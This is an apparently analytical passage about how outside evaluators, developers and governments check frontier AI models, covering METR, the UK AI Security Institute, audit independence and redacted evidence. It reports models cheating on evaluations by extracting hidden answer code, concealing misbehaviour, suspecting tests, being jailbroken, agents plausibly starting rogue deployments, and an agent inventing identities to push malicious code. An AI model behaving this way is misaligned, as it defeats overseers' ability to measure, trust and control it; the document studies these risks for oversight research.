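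If a review takes place, the policy's terms are fairly strong. Reviewers and their managers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, the trust must approve the choice of reviewers, and reviewers can publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. But the section on external review does not require Anthropic to respond to what they write. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether its conclusions were right.

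### What outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment. One is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether a test measures what it should, or review the argument that leads from the results to the release decision. Each method misses some problems. For example, reviewing a test's design won't reveal that someone ran it incorrectly, and reviewing an argument on paper shows how safeguards should work but not how they perform under stress.

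Outside evaluators provide what the Frontier Model Forum calls robustness by using their own methods or by trying to break the safeguards as an attacker would. The remaining function is supplementation, in which outsiders provide skills or staff the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who design a test for its internal team.

When a system card mentions a third-party assessment, it can be referring to any of these, and each supports different conclusions. An evaluator who tries its own attacks and finds little has not confirmed the developer's tests. A specialist who helps design those tests is closer to a temporary member of the internal team than to a check on it. Outside work is also most likely to replace internal work in supplementation, because the developer brings in outsiders for work it cannot do or has no time to do.

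The forum holds that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. Developers choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) deals with what a single evaluation can establish. It asks evaluators to state whether they are testing what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards withstand attack, or how it compares with other models. The answer affects the choice of harness. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry, and a model may complete a long task with one harness but fail with another. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A test that stops early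 therefore gives a lower bound on a model's ability.

The playbook also asks evaluators to look for five things that can distort a score: the model may exploit a flaw in the scoring, refuse the task, already know the answer, face an impossible task, or underperform on purpose. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers excluded successes the model had achieved through illegitimate shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test.

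All this would make evaluations more informative, and OpenAI helps with some of it, for example by advising evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and giving them access to the models' reasoning where they need it. But almost all of the playbook's demands apply to evaluators. It contains nothing on who at OpenAI must read a finding, how soon the company should respond, or what happens if the company disagrees.

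### How a limited test becomes a general assurance

A company that concludes from a test result that its model is safe is relying on the claims that the test measures a dangerous skill, that the model showed its full ability, and that the score is low enough to rule out serious help to an attacker. In their spring 2025 reports, leading developers often gave no argument for the last claim.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four knowledge and troubleshooting tests that OpenAI reported. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached the company's threshold, but did not explain which results would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its own threshold for biological weapons. It mentioned cut-off scores for many tests, but did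 not explain what most of those scores meant.

Developers also could not safely assume that their tests had shown a model's full ability. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for a Claude model that had scored 0.51 in METR's tests, though Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind raised its model's score on another test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. In such cases an outside evaluation can correct the developer's estimate of its model's ability if it tests the same abilities.

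In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

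Small omissions could greatly change a reader's impression. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test that asked for a single correct answer. When the test's creators later used a harder version that asked for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the earlier tie had concealed an improvement.

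Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one of the three reports, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met at all. No report specified what evidence would have shown its conclusion about the model's abilities to be wrong. This omission matters most for outside evaluators, because a developer that hasn't said what would count against its conclusion can acknowledge a worrying outside result as interesting without changing that conclusion. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

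Reporting has improved in some respects since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates the tests used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results counted. Anthropic's Risk Reports set out the whole argument instead of leaving readers to reconstruct it from scores. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies are also expanding their work with outside evaluators. Part of that work now takes place inside the companies. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's version of this arrangement will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends partly on what companies do when an evaluator finds something wrong.

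### What happens to adverse findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, 2026) is the broadest attempt to find out what developers do with outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed down the findings in stages.

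| Group of findings | How a finding qualified | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | A distinct finding about a frontier model | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | An empirical result about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Significant risks | Met criteria that the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
| No adequate public response | The company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response | 154 |

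Companies had left 86% of the significant findings without an adequate public response and had documented one for only 25 findings. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company documented it publicly and attributed it explicitly.

Governments and legislators did little to make up for this. Casper and colleagues found documentation that 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) were taken up in policy, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

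The 86% measures what companies disclose, and they may do more than that. A developer that hears of a flaw before the evaluator publishes may fix it quietly. It may include the fix in a general update, credit its own staff if they had already found the flaw, or withhold details that would help attackers. Some findings came from academics, whose work the company may not have commissioned or even noticed. A company may also have examined a finding and rejected it for good reason.

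OpenAI's playbook contains an example of how hard it is to tell whether a developer has acted on an outside evaluation. OpenAI reports there that experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack that got past the safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI uses the case to explain why evaluators should build realistic attack software, but does not mention whether it stopped the attack. It may well have done so, and may have described the fix elsewhere.

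To interpret the 86%, it would help to know how often developers publish what they do about problems their own teams find. If they rarely do, the figure mostly reflects general secrecy, but if they do so regularly, it looks much more like neglect of outsiders. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently and in a way that others can attribute and verify. Even this shortage of evidence is a serious weakness in a system of layered checks, because an evaluator who doesn't know whether a flaw remains can't tell whether to test again or raise the alarm.

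### A review that changed a report

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 shows what can happen when a developer engages with an outsider. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer they could choose was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%.

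In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's employee survey could not establish that a risk was very low, because an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic contacted the five employees who had originally chosen a higher answer, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

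METR began its official review on 6 March, when Anthropic gave it a non-public document with further evidence. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for expected changes. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, because leaving it out slightly overstated what the survey showed. These changes to the public report were still pending when METR published both versions.

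Anthropic's engagement here is evidence against the view that developers simply file evaluations away. The changes were small, however. METR's original review contained five significant issues and four minor ones, and the expected revisions removed one of each. The four significant issues that remained were the ones that concerned whether the argument worked:

- Anthropic had not shown that automated AI research would become dangerous before automated research in other fields.
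- The survey's answers were too coarse.
- Employees are probably poor judges of how AI affects their work, as METR's earlier experiments with software developers suggested.
- AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It therefore added evidence of its own, as a second checker should. But evidence from public use isn't available when a developer is first deciding whether to release a model.

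Anthropic also revised its report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work between 11 February and 3 March 2026, while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use. In an earlier pilot covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions, according to METR (2025).

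Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review of the research section, but it allowed publication and made no redactions. METR hopes to limit the company's control to redactions in future. If a developer can block a review that goes badly, a published review that went well is weak evidence about reviews in general.

Casper and colleagues probably would not have counted these revisions as responses, because they looked for changes to models, safeguards or access. Correcting a sentence in a risk report informs the public better but does not change the model. Their figure therefore leaves out one kind of influence outside evaluators have, though arguably a lesser one.

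### Replaced or ignored

Developers would meet the three conditions for mutual deference if outside testing had replaced their internal scrutiny, but there is little published evidence that it has. Developers ran about two thirds of the evaluations that system cards cite, and they treat outside results as a supplement to their own. They may still be deferring, because they might have run more tests if there had been no outside evaluators. But none of these policies or reports cites an outside evaluation as the reason for omitting an internal one.

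Supplementation is the most likely exception. If a developer asks biosecurity specialists to design its tests, or a government to test for dangers that involve classified knowledge, outsiders are doing work that its own staff are not. Usually, though, the developer lacks the expertise or clearance to do this work itself, so it is not doing less than it otherwise would. That could change over several years if the developer never hired its own specialists because it had access to outside ones.

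In the METR reviews, having an outside reader seems to have made Anthropic scrutinize its own work more, much as having a second inspector did for Cymek's first inspectors. Staff had to answer questions, hand over non-public evidence and revise claims they had already written. Anthropic's survey was weak evidence, but nothing in the review suggests that the company settled for it because METR would be checking.

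The findings of Casper and colleagues fit the idea that developers ignore evaluators better than the idea that developers rely on them in place of their own staff, because a developer that relied on evaluators would have to act on what they found. But this remains unproven while companies can act on findings without telling anyone. Under its legal framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable before it deploys the model. Those documents, together with the internal test plans from before and after the company commissioned an outside evaluation, would show whether its staff had dropped any tests and whether the outside results affected the decision.

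## Evaluators: narrow assignments and dependence on access

A competent, honest outside evaluation can still leave most of a model's dangers unexamined. Evaluators choose some of these gaps, while others result from a release date or the developer's decisions about access. An evaluator is deferring only if it leaves a gap because it counts on another checker to cover it.

### How an assignment narrows

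Evaluators often receive a model before its developer has finished it. METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center that tested several early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before the model came out in March 2023. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and they never received the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement would require testing the final model with fine-tuning. METR quoted this passage in 2024 when it explained why its work should not be considered an audit of GPT-4.

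Most evaluators also work through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. With this access they can measure many of the model's abilities, but they cannot see how employees use it inside the company or whether the company's monitoring would catch it misbehaving.

METR had better access by June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated too often for the measurement to work. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours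 if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An evaluator whose own test fails may end up relying partly on the developer's material. METR explained this openly, so a careful reader could give the conclusion less weight.

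METR had also narrowed the range of risks it assessed, concentrating on what the model could do rather than on its alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended). It considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. On alignment, it relied partly on incidents that OpenAI reported. OpenAI had caught the model in some fairly overt misbehaviour, and METR took this as a reassuring sign that the company would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking.

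Here METR came close to deferring to the developer's check, because its inference depended on monitoring that it could not validate in an evaluation of this kind. METR pointed out that a later model might seem better behaved only because it had learned to evade the monitors. Evaluators would need deep access to internal systems to tell the difference.

### From informal pilots to risk reports

In its 2024 statement, METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. It did all of this work under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform a release. METR said its priority was to develop the science of evaluation, which it could do without being an auditor.

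METR's access widened over the next two years. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage people's work. In March 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. One person can cover little in that time, but API access would not have exposed these systems at all.

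METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was a much larger exercise. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, got its approval to disclose particular non-public information, and then wrote the public report. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures.

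The pilot avoided some of the usual limits. METR assessed whole companies instead of one release and could study models before the public had them, and no company had the right to approve the joint report. But METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and described several concessions.

Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could have done so, and readers cannot rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

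METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR's work depends on good relationships with developers, and it acknowledged that this dependence had influenced the offer of a silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions.

Some of this is ordinary editorial caution, since an evaluator should leave out claims it cannot defend. But a regulator deciding which developer to inspect first would want the comparisons that METR avoided. METR made these concessions because it needed the companies' cooperation, which is closer to capture, even though no money changed hands. None of them is mutual deference, because METR did not make them expecting another checker to fill the gap.

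In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for August to October 2026, the next one listed after the four-company pilot. However, the assessment that METR published on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers only Anthropic and addresses a different question. The evaluators estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they spent more than eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews.

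| METR's work | What METR could examine | What the developer could control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Early versions, without fine-tuning | All disclosure outside the company |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | The best internal models and non-public information about their use and monitoring | Redactions and silent withdrawal, but not approval of the joint report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model and its reasoning, through an API | Approval of the published summary |
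| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redactions, but METR could disclose that there were some and whether its findings depended on them |

METR's freedom to publish has not grown steadily with its access. OpenAI had more control over a summary in June than the four companies had over the joint report a month earlier. At Anthropic, METR saw more than ever before, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

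METR has disagreed with its hosts despite close contact with them, for example in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator concerned only with protecting its access would be unlikely to publish either review, though it might still soften judgements that readers never see.

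### Narrow claims and generous readers

One defence of narrow evaluations is that an evaluator is accurate if it makes claims only about what it tested. On this view, if readers take a test of hacking skill for a verdict on a model's overall safety, the mistake is theirs. METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have legally blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR also said that OpenAI's review had not changed the evaluation's conclusions or tone.

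A narrow claim is also easier for others to repeat or refute than a general assurance, which would require methods that nobody has yet. But people tend to leave out a finding's limits when they report it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified this in its summary line, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

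Courts considered the same defence after a scandal over breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants before the French authorities stopped their sale in 2010. The implants carried the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the EU. PIP had chosen and paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to do the required assessment. TÜV reviewed the company's quality system and design documents, but the rules did not require it to test finished implants. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced each one in advance.

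Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case, C-219/15, that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or review a manufacturer's business records. But if the certifier had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left the conditions for liability to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June.

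French courts treated TÜV more harshly. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the judgment two years later. France's Court of Cassation overturned that reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in May 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

EU legislators widened the certifier's job rather than expecting patients to read certificates more carefully. The Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires certifiers to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices during it. The earlier directive allowed unannounced visits but did not require them.

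The defence of narrow scope was correct that the certificate approved a quality system and was not evidence about the gel in a particular implant. But patients had no practical way to learn this, and the people who understood the certificate's limits had little reason to explain them.

The EU court's exception is especially relevant to AI. It required a certifier with a narrow job to look further once it saw signs of trouble. METR saw such signs in GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It also explained what evaluators would need to examine if later models stopped showing these signs openly. But OpenAI had no duty to open its internal systems in response. A rule that evaluators must follow up on warning signs would achieve little unless developers also had to give them access.

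### The dispute over evaluators' independence

SE Gyges asked the critics' question in the title of a September 2026 essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI had already criticized evaluators more broadly, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*. The adviser says evaluations can prevent harm only if the law stops companies from building or releasing dangerous models. Without such laws, the adviser argues, evaluations help companies with their public relations and divert money and attention from the effort to pass those laws.

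The charge about the burden of proof is more fundamental. Experts have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The adviser concludes that developers should have to prove their work safe before they continue. In practice, developers are allowed to continue until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators have taken on that job, often at public or charitable expense.

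A narrow scope favours the developer when a release goes ahead unless an evaluator finds something alarming, because an untested question cannot produce an alarming finding. If the developer had to demonstrate safety first, it would want a wider scope, since every untested question would count against it. A narrow evaluation is therefore most worrying where a lack of objections is treated as approval, as it is for outside evaluators of frontier AI today.

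Readers who replied to the essay defended evaluators. One pointed out that laws regulating AI do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and said that evaluators had helped get such laws passed and implemented. The same reader argued that evaluators did not put the burden of proof on the public, because where the law does not restrict a product, people who want restrictions already have to persuade legislators. American drug manufacturers did not have to prove that their products worked until 1962, after decades of weaker regulation and public outcry over a disaster. Another reader suggested that a working profession of evaluators makes it easier to pass a law requiring companies to use them.

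These replies weaken the claim that evaluations are useless without a ban. But they don't change who bears the burden of proof in the adviser's account, and they explain why changing that may take time. The essay's claim that evaluations crowd out regulation is hard to test, because nobody knows what the same people and donors would otherwise have achieved.

The adviser also doubts that evaluators are independent. Developers decide when evaluators get access and on what terms, and the adviser reports hearing from insiders that they would lose API access if they publicly opposed the companies. The adviser also objects to the number of staff who move between developers and evaluators. One reply compared this to the movement between Wall Street and its regulators, which is hard to avoid when few people have the necessary expertise.

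The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published a standard for independent assessments called AEF-1. Its checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that this question does not cover people who have recently left such a company or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

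Both situations have arisen at METR. One evaluator on its Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the checklist question was still "No". METR itself disclosed these talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures. In the other case, a researcher who had left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

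AEF-1 also bars the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a competitor of that company from doing so. Bak-Coleman argues that no such checklist can deal with an evaluator's wish to be invited to the next evaluation.

This shows that the standard would not reliably alert readers to a conflict of interest, but not that such a conflict changed a finding. METR is better protected against financial pressure. It relies mainly on donations, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although it uses a significant amount of free model access that they provide. It depends on developers mostly for access. METR also receives money from other checkers, as the UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical assistance. If those bodies and METR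 later agree about a model, their agreement may partly reflect shared methods.

### What happened when Gujarat's auditors stopped answering to their clients

The critics can point to incentives, but they have little evidence of how much independence would change AI evaluations. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured this effect for pollution audits.

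Industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the existing one.

Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff returned to some plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

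Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that they were choosing numbers that would pass. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

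The plants also cut their emissions by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. Because reports were more truthful, those plants had reason to expect the regulator to notice them.

This is strong evidence that the terms of an auditor's job can determine what the auditor reports. But the changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Repeated readings may have been essential, because an auditor who no longer needs to please a client can still save effort by inventing numbers. In Gujarat a second checker made the first more careful, as individual feedback did in the Berlin experiments. In both cases the checkers knew that someone would score their work.

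AI evaluators start from a better position than Gujarat's auditors, who were reporting false numbers on a large scale. Critics have produced no evidence of comparable misreporting by METR, which also takes no money from the developers it evaluates. Other arrangements are closer to the old Gujarat system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside the company, but has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

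Payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. Random assignment would be harder, because developers would have to accept evaluators they had not chosen. Repeat measurements would be harder still. An inspector can take a second sample from a chimney, but a second AI evaluator would need the same access to the model, internal data and staff time as the first. Without that access, others can judge an evaluator only by the evidence it publishes.

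### Public conclusions from private evidence

Evaluators with the deepest access often learn things they cannot publish. One response is to publish a conclusion that depends on a developer's private information, which the report leaves out. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean the term as an accusation. Readers have to trust the assessor's honesty and judgement. The term does not cover reporting a simple fact that readers cannot check, because they then only have to believe that the assessor isn't lying.

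Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so Anthropic prefers to show it to evaluators, who can then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Otherwise, outsiders may never see the information. A report based on evidence that one competent outsider has examined is worth more than the company's word alone.

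Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that developers' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify, that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk, and that evaluators should therefore work like scientists and produce evidence that other people can interpret for themselves. This would let developers learn from one another's safety practices, allow researchers outside the industry to join the debate over standards, and expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the companies. Cotra considers METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI a partial success because careful readers could interpret its evidence about as well as Cotra could.

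Six weeks after Cotra's essay appeared, METR published the heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. The redactions mattered because much of what Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. The published figures were uncertain too. METR's main measure, which combines scores on many tests, had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, as Bot Mutiny reports. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. An outside researcher who doubts that guess cannot examine most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

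METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where they are relying on METR's judgement, which is more than they learned from the Frontier Risk Report in May, but it does not help them decide whether that judgement is sound.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. This reason has some force even for people who care only about safety, since a report about dangerously rapid progress would defeat its own purpose if it sped up everyone else. The argument is weaker for evidence about safety measures, which Cotra wants competitors to copy. Transparency may therefore be wise for some kinds of evidence and not others, but the company with the commercial interest currently decides what to withhold.

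Shlegeris also asks what an assessor should do when a developer withholds information. If the assessor gives its best guess, a developer with something to hide does better by staying silent. If it assumes the worst, developers have a reason to cooperate, but its ratings may be wrong, and employees who know more will dismiss them. The rating project AI Lab Watch initially marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, which made the project less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris adds that Redwood depends less than some other assessors on official relationships with developers, so losing those relationships would not threaten its existence.

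As an intermediate solution, a public body could read the evidence in confidence. The chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November 2026. A week later White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee can accept METR's conclusions without verification or disregard them, but it cannot check them as justified reliance would require.

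## Governments: relying on what developers report about themselves

The Commons committee asked about the evidence missing from METR's assessment of Anthropic but did not get to see it. Most government bodies that oversee frontier AI have a similar problem, because they depend largely on access the developer grants or documents it wrote. Whether this reliance is reasonable depends on what each body learns beyond what the developer chose to tell it.

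### Britain's secondary check

In February 2024, three months after its launch, the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), described itself as "not a regulator" and as providing "a secondary check". It did not aim to designate any system safe, gave developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy, and was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". It had about two dozen researchers and could not test every model.

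A secondary check requires a primary one, which the statement left to the companies. This was a sensible way to describe a small new body. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* added the scientific reason that the methods were too immature for anyone to certify a system as safe.

According to the same document, when choosing what to test, the institute favoured risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise, and areas "that will not be duplicative to efforts elsewhere". The last criterion comes close to the kind of record that would demonstrate deference, but it is a general policy and does not identify any question the institute left out. Dividing the work is wise if the efforts elsewhere are good, but the document does not describe how the institute would find out whether they are.

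Time also limits how deep the tests go. The institute planned to start with automated tests that take a few days. It would move on to expert attacks or studies with human participants, which can take several weeks, only if the first results were worrying. The institute said it was an open question how far the quick tests could stand in for the longer ones. If the quick tests missed a dangerous ability, the longer ones would not be run under this plan.

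The AI Security Institute has since grown substantially without gaining any authority, and now calls itself a research organisation within government. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It says that its work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models and lets it support their safety decisions. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), however, reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both accounts may be true if companies share some of their methods and withhold the rest.

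There is decent evidence that this voluntary check finds safety problems. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times, and its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the newest version of ChatGPT. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister credits the institute with finding many vulnerabilities that companies fixed before release. The answer does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell how serious they were or whether the companies would have found them anyway.

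Testing a model directly can also reveal things nobody thought to report. In late July 2026 the institute gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented online identities to try to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed and the institute found no real-world harm, but the government's own test had created the danger.

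British ministers have for years considered giving the institute a legal basis. An earlier government promised to do so, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but the stated aim was to strengthen voluntary collaboration. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, and pointed out that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already provide early access to their main models. In September, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements applied to incidents in which AI agents escape their tests.

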